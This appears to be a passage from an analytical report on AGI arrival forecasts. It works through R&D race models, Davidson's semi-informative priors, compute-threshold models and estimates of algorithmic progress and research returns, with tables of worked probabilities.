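Some inventions fail to appear because they are impossible, or because everyone is pursuing them in a way that cannot work. Hussain contrasts synthetic human insulin with cold fusion. When Eli Lilly organized a race to make the insulin in the 1970s, researchers believed that all four stages of the work were feasible and that only the timing was in doubt. In 1989, two scientists at the University of Utah announced that they had apparently produced energy by fusion at room temperature. Other laboratories rushed to reproduce the result, but most failed, and research fell to a low level but did not stop entirely.

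Economists have modelled this kind of doubt since the 1990s. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, studied firms that do not know the true hazard rate of their own research. A rival's success at an intermediate stage puts the rival ahead, but it also suggests that the project is easier than the firms had feared. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, found that when success doesn't come, firms grow pessimistic, cut their research and may leave the race.

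Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, study a similar choice between a safe option and a risky one that may never succeed. An earlier version, Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), gives the rule for updating p, the probability that the risky option is good. Each short period dt without a breakthrough lowers p by λp(1 − p)dt, where λ is the rate at which a good option produces breakthroughs. A breakthrough raises p to 1.

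For AGI, the risky option might be a research route such as building ever larger versions of current designs. Suppose a forecaster initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the route can work at all. If it can, the hazard accumulated so far is 1, which gives a 37% chance of no AGI by now. If it can't, the chance of no AGI by now is 100%. Because AGI hasn't arrived, her probability that the route can work falls from 50% to 0.37/(0.37 + 1), or 27%.

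Her arrival probability is now her 27% confidence that the route works, multiplied by the chance that future spending succeeds if it does. Past spending without success lowers this probability by reducing her confidence in the route, while future spending raises it by increasing the chance of success if the route works. The table shows both effects.

| Accumulated hazard so far, without success | Probability that the route works | Arrival probability if future hazard is 1 | Arrival probability if future hazard is 3 |
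|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32% | 48% |
| 1 | 27% | 17% | 26% |
| 2 | 12% | 8% | 11% |
| 3 | 5% | 3% | 5% |

After the first failure, tripling the planned effort raises her forecast from 17% to 26%, still below her original 32%. No budget could raise it above 27%, because more spending doesn't help if the approach cannot work. In the simple model with a known, positive λ, by contrast, enough spending always brings the probability close to 100%.

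If AGI doesn't arrive during a spending boom, the yearly forecasts rise and then fall sharply. Suppose the forecaster again starts out 50% confident that the route works, and that the hazard, if it does, is 0.1 in the first year and doubles every year as spending grows. Her chance of seeing AGI in the coming year would be about 5% at first, then 9%, 14% and 18% in the next three years, before dropping to 15% in the fifth year and 4% in the sixth. For the first four years, the growth in spending outweighs her growing doubts. After that, so much has been spent without success that her doubts quickly outweigh the growth in spending. Someone who had seen only the first four forecasts might easily expect the rise to continue.

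All of these figures depend on the accumulated hazard, and estimating it requires a value for λ, assuming the route works. Someone who thinks the route needs a thousand times more computing power would put the accumulated hazard close to zero and treat failure so far as almost no evidence against the route. A critic who believes the industry has already given the route a fair trial would put it at 2 or 3 and treat the same failure as strong evidence against it. The two can disagree in this way even if they agree on the formula and on how much has been spent.

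When researchers can switch between approaches, failure is also ambiguous, because it may mean either that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. Wu (2026) makes this point in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* and gives AGI as an example, since a developer may not know which design to use or how large it must be. Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being sound and, independently, the problem has a 50% chance of being easy. A sound approach would have accumulated a hazard of 1 by now if the problem is easy, and 0.1 if it is hard. After failure, the probability that the approach is sound falls to 39%, and the probability that the problem is easy falls to 42%.

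The second change also affects approaches that nobody has tried. A new approach is still 50% likely to be sound, but its chance of succeeding with the same amount of effort falls from 18% to 16%. Trying the old approach again would have about a 10% chance, so it makes sense to move on. If several approaches fail, the more likely explanation becomes that the problem is hard, and the early failures become weaker evidence against those approaches. Wu finds that the best strategy alternates between inventing new approaches and returning to abandoned ones, whereas returning never makes sense when the difficulty is known. Failure of one approach to AGI is therefore some evidence against AGI arriving soon by any approach, but it is stronger evidence against the approach that failed.

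### Where AI research departs from the model

The basic model has no memory of past work, and *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that such a contest isn't really a race, because nobody can pull ahead. AI research builds on earlier work, which changes what past failure implies about future success. Suppose effort is constant but the hazard is proportional to all the research done so far. The hazard was then low in the early years, so failure in those years is only weak evidence against later success. If future effort is a tenth of past effort, the upper limit on the arrival probability is 47%, compared with 26% in the model without memory.

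Memory also makes budgets harder to interpret. In Doraszelski's model, a firm tends to cut its research spending as its knowledge grows, because its past work already gives it a good chance of success. A falling budget could therefore mean that a firm is close to success, whereas in Malueg and Tsutsui's model it means that the firm is becoming less confident of succeeding.

The assumption of a single prize fits AI poorly too. AI companies earn money from systems that fall far short of AGI, and a firm that came second could probably still sell its own version. These revenues affect how much firms spend more than what that spending achieves. In the first example with five firms, a consolation prize of $40 billion for each loser would cut total spending from $80 billion to $48 billion. But sales of existing products can also pay for research that no investor would fund for a distant prize alone.

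A more serious problem for forecasting is that the model allows only two outcomes, success and failure. GPT-5's score of 57% on a test of general intelligence counts as a failure, just as a score of zero would. If research advances towards a known endpoint, years without AGI may still bring it closer, and treating them as bad news is a mistake. Gan's model has this kind of steady advance towards an endpoint. AI capability rises from 0 to 1 over 18 months, and the laboratory needs about 15 of those months to get halfway because research speeds up as AI improves. Cutting the share of computing devoted to research from 50% to 25% increases the total time only from 18 months to 22.1, partly because total computing doubles every six months.

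Gan can calculate these dates because the model specifies how much progress remains. For AGI, people disagree about what would count as reaching it and whether current measures track progress towards it. Choi's model offers a compromise, in which intermediate successes are evidence about difficulty but don't determine how much progress remains. That would help a great deal if researchers could agree on the stages, as the insulin researchers did, though outsiders still might not hear of every success. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a race in which firms announce early successes but may hide later ones to keep their rivals pessimistic, so a laboratory's silence is weaker evidence of failure than it seems.

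Finally, the formula treats spending as decided in advance, although firms adjust it as they see results. Doraszelski recounts that after Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sharply increased its pace. If good results in AI also lead firms to spend more, a forecaster who compares spending with progress will overestimate γ, because some of the spending is an effect of the progress.

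Bad results matter as much for later years, because they discourage spending. In Hussain's model, a firm's research effort equals the effort it would make if it knew the invention was possible, multiplied by the probability it assigns to the invention being possible. Failures lower that probability, and it falls faster when there are more rivals because firms learn from each other's failures. Effort can still rise for a while if a firm with no doubts would increase its effort over time. But growing doubt holds spending back, so the six-year boom described above, in which spending keeps doubling while confidence in the route collapses, may well end early. A forecaster who uses announced budgets for later years should multiply each of those years' chances of invention by the probability that investors are still funding the work.

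## Counting past effort as failed attempts

Seventy years of AI research without AGI limit how high the chance of success per unit of effort can be, but a forecaster needs a prior to turn that limit into a probability. Davidson proposed one in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned only how much research and computing went into AI each year and whether AGI had arrived. His central estimate was that in 2021 this person should assign a probability of about 8% to AGI arriving by 2036.

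### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson started from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's formula for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, and assumed at the outset that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After N trials with no success, his rule gives the next trial a 1/(N + 2) chance, which is the fraction of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

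AI research conventionally dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so there had been 64 years of failure by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

Davidson considers this far too high. By the same rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within one year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91% probability, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The answer also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. With two-year trials the ten-year probability is 83%, and with one-month trials it is 99%.

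### The update rule

Davidson's version has four inputs that a forecaster can change. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance she would have given the first trial before any research began. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failures change her mind. She must also choose a start date, from which failures count, and decide what a trial is. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

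v / (n + v/f)

Davidson writes this as 1/(1/f + n/v), dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by v. The forecaster begins as if she had already seen v successes in v/f trials, so her initial estimate is f. Each real failure then adds one trial and no successes. Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2 and v is 1.

Suppose a trial is a calendar year, f is 1/300 and v is 1. If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failed years, from 1957 to 2026. The chance of AGI in 2027 is then 1/370. If 2027 fails too, the chance in 2028 is 1/371, and so on down to 1/379 in 2036. The chance that all ten years fail is

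369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

because everything in between cancels. The chance of AGI in 2027–2036 is therefore 10/379, or 2.6%. The same method gives 16/379, or 4.2%, for 2021–2036, which matches Davidson's published figure.

The choice of v matters most after many failures. If f is 1/100 and a century passes without success, the chance of success in the following year falls to 1/200 if v is 1, to 1/110 if v is 10, and to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1. A high v suits someone who is confident about how hard the problem is. As v grows without limit, failures stop affecting the estimate and the rule becomes a constant, known hazard rate. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With f at 1/300, his forecast for 2036 varies only from 3.6% to 4.2% across that range.

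The start date can matter more. Some people might start counting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Starting then raises the forecast for 2036 from 8.9% to 12% if f is 1/100, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% if f is 1/300.

Both forecasts would fall to 0.22% if the count of failed attempts began in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then. But this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 amount to only 139 to 220 trials, and the forecast with f at 1/300 falls to about 3%.

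### Choosing the first-trial probability

The calendar forecast is most sensitive to f. Davidson set f by looking at four reference classes, groups of cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | Reasoning | Suggested f | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is explicitly trying to build | Eleven past examples took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | Most |
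| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | A high f for all of them would predict too many breakthroughs per decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Such changes are very rare; he assumes two so far | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 open conjectures each year | About 1/170 | Least |

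Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. The eleven technologies are also a biased sample, since fields that reached their goals are easier to list than fields that didn't. He chose the cautious estimate of 1/300 partly to correct for this.

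The next table shows what different values of f imply when v is 1 and counting starts in 1956. The last column applies if 2026 ends without AGI.

| f per year | AGI within the first 100 years of research | AGI in 2021–2036 | AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
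| 1/3,000 | 3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Failure so far is strong evidence against extreme optimism, but it should change the forecast of someone who always expected AGI to be hard only a little. Seventy failed years reduce the yearly chance under Laplace's rule from 1/2 to 1/72, but they reduce a starting yearly chance of 1/300 only to 1/370. Davidson concludes that a forecast for 2036 much below 5% has to come mainly from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, rather than from the decades of failed attempts.

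### Why a trial is a percentage

In the calendar version, a year in which the industry spends $10 million on research counts the same as a year in which it spends $100 billion. Davidson's other two versions count effort. One defines a trial as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years that have gone into AI, and the other as a 1% rise in the largest amount of computing used to develop a single AI system. A tenfold rise in either quantity makes about 231 trials, because 1.01^231 is about 10. A doubling makes about 70, whether the total goes from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 or from one million to two million.

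Davidson derives this from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects current research. If it is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, new ideas are getting harder to find. If φ is less than 1, the equation has the solution

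A = kR^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ)

with R standing for all researcher-years so far and k for another constant. The condition on φ fits the twentieth century, when the number of researchers grew exponentially but technology advanced at a fairly steady rate.

A 1% rise in R therefore always raises A by the same percentage. If φ is 0.5, m is 2 and A rises by 2.01%. Davidson assumes that every 1% rise in A is equally likely to produce AGI, so every 1% rise in R is equally likely to produce it too. The same assumption would justify counting individual researcher-years as trials only if φ were exactly 1, and he knows of no evidence for that.

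His assumption about A mainly reflects ignorance. Someone who has no idea whether AGI needs a million researcher-years or a billion has little reason to think one tenfold range more likely than another.

Counting dollars instead of percentage increases can produce a very different forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has spent $100 billion on AI research and will spend another $900 billion, that v is 1, and that f is high enough for past failures to dominate the result. If every $1 billion is a trial, there have been 100 failures and 900 trials remain, which gives a 90% chance of AGI. If every 1% rise in total spending is a trial and the count starts at $1 million, there have been 1,157 failures and 231 trials remain, which gives a 17% chance.

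A drawback of the percentage method is that its result depends on the size of the field when the count begins. Starting at $1 billion instead of $1 million raises the result from 17% to 33%. The starting point matters less when f is low.

A constant budget also buys fewer percentage trials every year. Spending $100 billion adds 10% to a total of $1 trillion, but only 5% to a total of $2 trillion. The yearly hazard is roughly proportional to this year's effort divided by all effort so far, whereas in the research-race formula it depends on this year's effort alone. If an investment boom levels off and spending stays at its peak, this method therefore implies that the yearly chance of AGI will fall.

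Neither effort version counts money that goes on higher salaries or on computing that only serves customers.

### Converting years into effort

Davidson derives the first-trial probability for a 1% rise in effort from the yearly one. For researcher-years, he assumes that a field growing at a typical rate should get the same forecast as in the calendar version. His typical rate is 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research effort from 1930 to 2014. A year of such growth contains 4.2 trials, so an f of 1/300 per year becomes about 1/1,270 per trial.

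AI research has grown faster than that. Davidson's preferred estimate, based on the number of published papers, is 11% a year, which gives 10.5 trials. This raises the forecast for 2036 from 4% to 8%. Estimates from other sources range from 3% to 21%, which would put the forecast between 3% and 11%.

The computing version also needs a rate for converting research into computing. OpenAI had found that better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, which is about five and a half halvings. Total research effort had roughly doubled over that time. Davidson therefore treated one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of computing, though he tried values from one to ten.

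He started the count with the computing that $1 could buy in 1956. This gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run cost $100 million by then, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Calculations that set f from estimates of the brain's computation gave higher figures, and including them brought his central estimate based on computing to 15%.

| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, counting from 2000 |
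|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% rise in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% rise in largest computing input | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are probabilities of AGI by 2036, as of 2021. The low and high columns also use slower or faster growth in research and computing. In the computing row, a late start already has half the weight in the central figure.

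To combine the versions, Davidson gave each an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that had made AGI by 2020 look likely. This reweighting can change the forecast a lot when the versions differ widely. For example, if yearly f values of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weights, the failures up to 2020 change those weights to 7%, 36% and 56%. The forecast for 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% with equal weights.

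Davidson's central estimate was about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. For 2100, it was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. The 1% figure comes from an f of 1/1,000, no weight on computing and a 20% initial chance that AGI is impossible. The 18% figure comes from an f of 1/100, most of the weight on the effort versions and a start date that is usually recent.

### Updating the 2021 forecast

All of these estimates are several years old. Davidson calculated how they would change if AGI had not arrived by 2025, and his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. But this calculation still uses his 2021 projections for research and computing, and the largest training runs have grown much faster than he projected.

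The largest training run in Davidson's data was GPT-3's in 2020, which cost about $4.6 million. He expected the largest run in 2036 to cost $1 billion in his central case and $100 million in his cautious one. OpenAI's final training run for GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million, so spending passed his cautious figure for 2036 within about five years. If computing also became cheaper at the rate he assumed, GPT-4.5 used roughly 300 times as much computing as GPT-3. That increase counts as about 570 of the roughly 1,000 trials that his central case allowed for the whole period to 2036.

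The table gives a rough update of each version for 2027–2036, assuming that 2026 ends without AGI. It keeps Davidson's formulas, a yearly f of 1/300, a v of 1 and the 1956 start date. It treats GPT-4.5 as the largest run so far, and it leaves out the brain-based calculations and the possibility that AGI is impossible.

| What counts as a trial | Assumption about growth | AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
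| Calendar year | None needed | 2.6% |
| 1% rise in researcher-years | 11% a year throughout | 5.0% |
| 1% rise in researcher-years | 21% a year since 2021 | 8.5% |
| 1% rise in largest computing input | Largest run costs $1 billion in 2036 | 3.8% |
| 1% rise in largest computing input | Largest run costs $100 billion in 2036 | 7.5% |

The boom has not made the computing forecasts higher than in 2021. The extra computing since 2020 has not produced AGI, so it now counts as failed trials, and only future growth can raise the probability. Even a 250-fold rise in the cost of the largest run leaves the chance below 8%, because a yearly f of 1/300 translates into a median requirement of about 6,300 computing trials, or 27 orders of magnitude above the 1956 starting point. Developers have covered about 20 of those. A forecaster who has other reasons to think AGI requires fewer than 27 will get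 a much higher probability from the same spending.

### Objections and replies

Some critics say that AI research had no identifiable first trial, and that even if it had, the odds on that trial would have no bearing on later ones. But the rule doesn't really need a first trial. Someone who started with f at 1/10 and saw ten failures is in the same position as someone who starts today with f at 1/20, provided v is 1 for both. A forecaster could therefore ignore 1956 and start with a 1/370 chance for 2027. The length of a trial doesn't matter much either if she sets f from a longer period, such as a 25% chance of success in the first century. She still has to justify the 25%, which is the harder part of the objection to answer.

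A second complaint is that research progress accumulates, while the rule treats each trial as independent, with the same chance of success. Davidson discusses this problem at length in his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report. He also tested a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements. In this model, AGI is very unlikely in the early years, and its yearly chance rises before slowly declining. When he kept the chance of success in the first century at 25%, the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred.

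The change is small because this model contains no information about how many achievements are still missing. But Davidson calculates that if each missing achievement follows Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% with one missing, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. His claim that other reasonable models would change the answer by less than a factor of two therefore holds only for someone who doesn't know how many are missing.

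Davidson also accepts that the rule works badly for anyone who is confident of an upper limit on the effort required. Suppose a forecaster knows that AGI needs at least 10^20 computing operations and is 90% sure it needs no more than 10^40. If each tenfold increase is a trial and v is 1, the rule puts more than half of the probability below 10^23, although the forecaster has no reason to favour the low end. Davidson recommends spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in such cases. Each failure then raises the chance that the next trial succeeds, because fewer trials remain.

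The choice of reference classes is harder to defend. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer of Davidson's report, identifies this choice and the upward adjustments for effort as the most important parts of the framework. (The explainer mislabels 4% as the first-trial probability; it is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.) Reviewers suggested other classes, and Davidson agrees that the choice is subjective. He proposed testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, which would at least show whether it gives sensible probabilities for other inventions. Epoch AI still takes the results as a reason not to dismiss AGI within this century.

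One academic reviewer objected to expressing this kind of uncertainty as a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads, although we know much more about the first. The framework captures part of this difference, since a low v makes a forecaster change her mind faster and Davidson gives weight to several rules. But the final 8% doesn't show how confident anyone should be in it, so his range of 1% to 18% is more informative than his central estimate.

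The largest omission is evidence about what AI systems can do. Davidson left it out so that people could adjust his starting point for themselves. In 2021 he thought that the weakness of existing systems should lower the probability of AGI in the next few years. Systems have improved so much since then that their abilities may now raise it. Suppose a forecaster starts from his 4.6% and thinks systems as capable as today's are ten times as probable if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Her probability rises to 33%, or to 21% if she starts from the 2.6% of the calendar version. She risks counting the same evidence twice, though, because AI's recent successes are also part of why the number of researchers and the size of training runs have grown so quickly.

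## From dollars to computing power to a required level

Davidson's method treats every 1% rise in computing as one more attempt at AGI. A threshold model instead assumes that AGI becomes possible once developers can train a system with a certain amount of computing. Nobody knows that amount, so the forecaster spreads her probability over a range of amounts and estimates when developers will reach each one.

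These models measure the amount as effective compute, the number of operations used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the operations, effective compute doubles. For a single training run,

effective compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add up when measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

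### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster's median guess is that AGI needs 100,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run (5 orders of magnitude more). She is very unsure, so she uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude. Effective compute grows by 1 order of magnitude a year, so it will reach her median in five years.

Her arrival probability is slightly below 50% because the curve puts 4.8% of its weight on amounts that developers have already reached without producing AGI. Excluding them leaves 95.2 percentage points, of which 45.2 fall within the next five orders of magnitude. The five-year probability is therefore 45.2/95.2, or 47%. The table shows how this probability changes when she varies one assumption at a time.

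| Change | AGI within 5 years | AGI within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 95% |
| Spending doubles at once, then grows as before | 52% | 96% |
| Spending stays frozen, so growth is 0.6 a year | 21% | 61% |
| Median of 8 instead of 5 | 16% | 75% |
| Median of 2 instead of 5 | 79% | 99% |
| Standard deviation of 6 instead of 3 | 37% | 75% |

Permanently doubling spending adds only 0.3 orders of magnitude, which growth would have supplied in under four months. Raising the figure from 47% to 61% would take ten times the spending. Freezing spending has a larger effect because the loss builds up every year. The row for frozen spending assumes that spending had been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which supplies 0.4 of the yearly order of magnitude, and that cheaper computing and better algorithms keep supplying the other 0.6.

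The median estimate of how much computing power AGI requires matters even more over five years, and forecasters have to set it by judgment. Two forecasters with the same spending data could put the chance of AGI in that time at 79% and 16% because one thinks it needs 2 more orders of magnitude of computing power and the other thinks it needs 8.

In this model the yearly chance of AGI rises from about 5% in the first year to 21% in the fifth, whereas under Davidson's rule it falls if growth is steady. If five years pass without AGI, the forecaster becomes more optimistic about the near future and gives it a 90% chance in the next five, because her bell curve gives little probability to requirements above 10 orders of magnitude. It would be wiser to allow some chance that no amount of computing power is enough. If she puts 20% on that, her five-year forecast starts at 38% and rises to 61%,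 instead of 90%, after five years without AGI.

### Dollars, chips and operations

For most of the history of computing, falling prices added far more computing power than rising budgets did. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, estimated the American stock of computing power from each year's investment, how much computing a dollar could buy and how fast machines wear out. The stock doubled roughly every two years, and nearly all of that growth came from lower prices, so a forecaster could have ignored budgets and still done fairly well.

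Spending now accounts for a much larger share of the growth in computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. If the computing power a dollar buys still doubles every two years, lower prices multiply capacity by about 1.4 a year, and larger purchases must supply the remaining factor of 2.3. Spending would then account for about 70% of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

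Growth that depends on spending is harder to sustain. If the five large firms' capex kept growing 2.3 times a year, it would rise from $755 billion to about $49 trillion in five years, far more than the American economy now produces in a year. Cunningham and colleagues list this as one argument against a coming acceleration, since AI research could "run out of GDP".

Converting a firm's dollars into operations takes some guesswork. When Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did this for OpenAI in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, they had to guess which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how much of the time the chips were in use. A factor-of-two error would shift the result by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computing power AGI requires. If the estimate is off by the same factor every year, the growth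 rate isn't affected.

A bigger problem is that no developer puts all of its computing into one training run. Final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A developer in that position could put all of its computing into a single run and make that run up to ten times larger without spending more, but it would have to give up the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

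Physical shortages can also keep the number of chips from growing as fast as spending. If spending doubles while chip factories can deliver only 50% more, the price per chip rises by a third. A forecaster who looks only at the budget will record a gain of 0.30 orders of magnitude when the true gain is 0.18.

### Better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency doesn't appear in anybody's accounts. Researchers infer it by comparing AI models from different years and estimating how much less computing the later ones needed to perform equally well. Cunningham and colleagues collected several such estimates:

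| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data | 1.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | Pretraining | 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All stages of training | 3.5 times |
| Ho, 2026 | All stages of training | 10 times |

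The choice among these estimates greatly changes the result of the worked example. If spending contributes 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and cheaper computing contributes 0.15, the five-year probability of AGI is 29% when algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, 49% when they improve 3-fold and 81% when they improve 10-fold. Better data would help, because public estimates of how much computing developers used to train their models have been poor since 2024.

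The smaller gains for small models suggest that some new methods may work only with a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising only A to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000, while raising both to 1,000 increases it to a million. If capability depends on A and T in anything like this way, a spending freeze would also make part of the algorithmic progress ineffective, and the 21% in the worked example is too high.

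A less worrying explanation for the same evidence is that researchers may have looked for methods that suit huge training runs because they expected to have the computing power. With less of it, they might have found other methods.

### The amount of computing AGI requires

Early forecasters based the required computing power on the human brain. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each estimated how many operations the brain performs per second and projected when computers would match it. Moravec's 1988 forecast was 2010, but in 1999 he changed it to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both forecast the late 2020s. The table follows the history in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and shows how later models connected spending to computing power, and computing power to the required level.

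| Model | Where the requirement comes from | How better algorithms enter | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's "Biological Anchors", 2020 | Computing needed to train something like a human brain | As a projected trend, converted into extra computing | 2050 |
| Davidson's compute-centric model, 2023 | The same, plus the gap between automating 20% of tasks and all of them | From research that AI gradually takes over | 2040 |
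| Epoch AI's GATE, 2025 | The same as Davidson | The same as Davidson | 2034 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | AI performance on coding tasks, projected forward | From research in which AI first takes over the coding, then the choice of experiments | 2032, for full automation of coding |

The dates are not strictly comparable because the targets differ. Much of the change in the dates also comes from new data rather than new theory. Computing and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that updating his model for this alone brings its median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

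The AI Futures Project dropped the comparison with the brain because it considers performance on tests better evidence. It starts from the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The forecasters extend this trend and guess how long a horizon an AI system needs before it could replace a company's entire coding staff. They then adjust for changes in the supply of computing, for AI's own help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling is easier than the last.

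The forecast depends heavily on the guess about the required horizon. If the current horizon is 16 hours, a working month is 3.4 doublings away and a working year is 7. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches a working month in two years and a working year in four. If it doubles every four months, it reaches them in 14 and 28 months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. But METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short, so the trend is becoming harder to check as forecasters rely on it more.

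Changes to a model can shift its forecast more than new data does. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its median forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because it had improved how it modelled AI's contribution to research. The model's median was late 2030, but Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, set his own at mid-2032, largely to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. The project describes many of its inputs as intuitive guesses.

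| Input | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Spending | Company accounts, and press reports for private developers |
| Operations per dollar | Measured chip prices and speeds, with guesses about which chips a firm uses and how fully |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Inference from test results, with estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year |
| Effective compute AGI requires | Judgement, based on the brain or on a projected trend |
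| Uncertainty about that requirement | Judgement |

### Diminishing returns to research

Algorithmic progress is partly something that money buys, so a full model needs a rule for how much research it takes. Most use the idea production function,

dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency and E is research effort. This is the Jones equation that Davidson used to justify counting percentages, with 1 − β in place of φ and a new exponent, λ, which describes how much faster research goes when more effort goes into it at the same time. A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly.

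When effort E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E, so λ/β is the return to research. If it is 1, making algorithms ten times better takes a tenfold increase in effort over the same period. At 0.825 it takes a 16-fold increase, and at 1.39 a fivefold one.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) measured this ratio for several kinds of software. The best data came from computer chess, where the central estimate was 0.825. The 90% intervals for the other fields are very wide:

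| Field | 90% interval for λ/β |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Even the chess figure is shaky, because *Estimating Idea Production* had no way to correct for the tendency of success to attract more research.

For AI research itself, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes central values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which give a ratio λ/β of about 1.39. The values come from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 working paper led by Alan Chan, which also cites an estimate of the ratio with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Of all these intervals, only the one for satisfiability solvers excludes a ratio of 1, the dividing line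 once AI does its own research.

The ratio determines how fast algorithms improve in the long run, but the initial effect of a sudden rise in spending depends only on λ. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that λ is 0.5, so doubling research effort overnight would make progress 41% faster. With the working paper's value of 1.40, it would make progress 164% faster. Part of the difference arises because effort is measured as computing in *Agreements Have a Clock* and as researchers in the working paper.

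*GATE* (2025) measures effort in dollars and bases its return of 1.25 on the estimates in *Estimating Idea Production*. Its documentation uses a λ of 0.4 to set β, but a neighbouring calculation uses 0.14. With the lower λ and the same β, the return would be 0.44, so these default values are worth checking before reuse.

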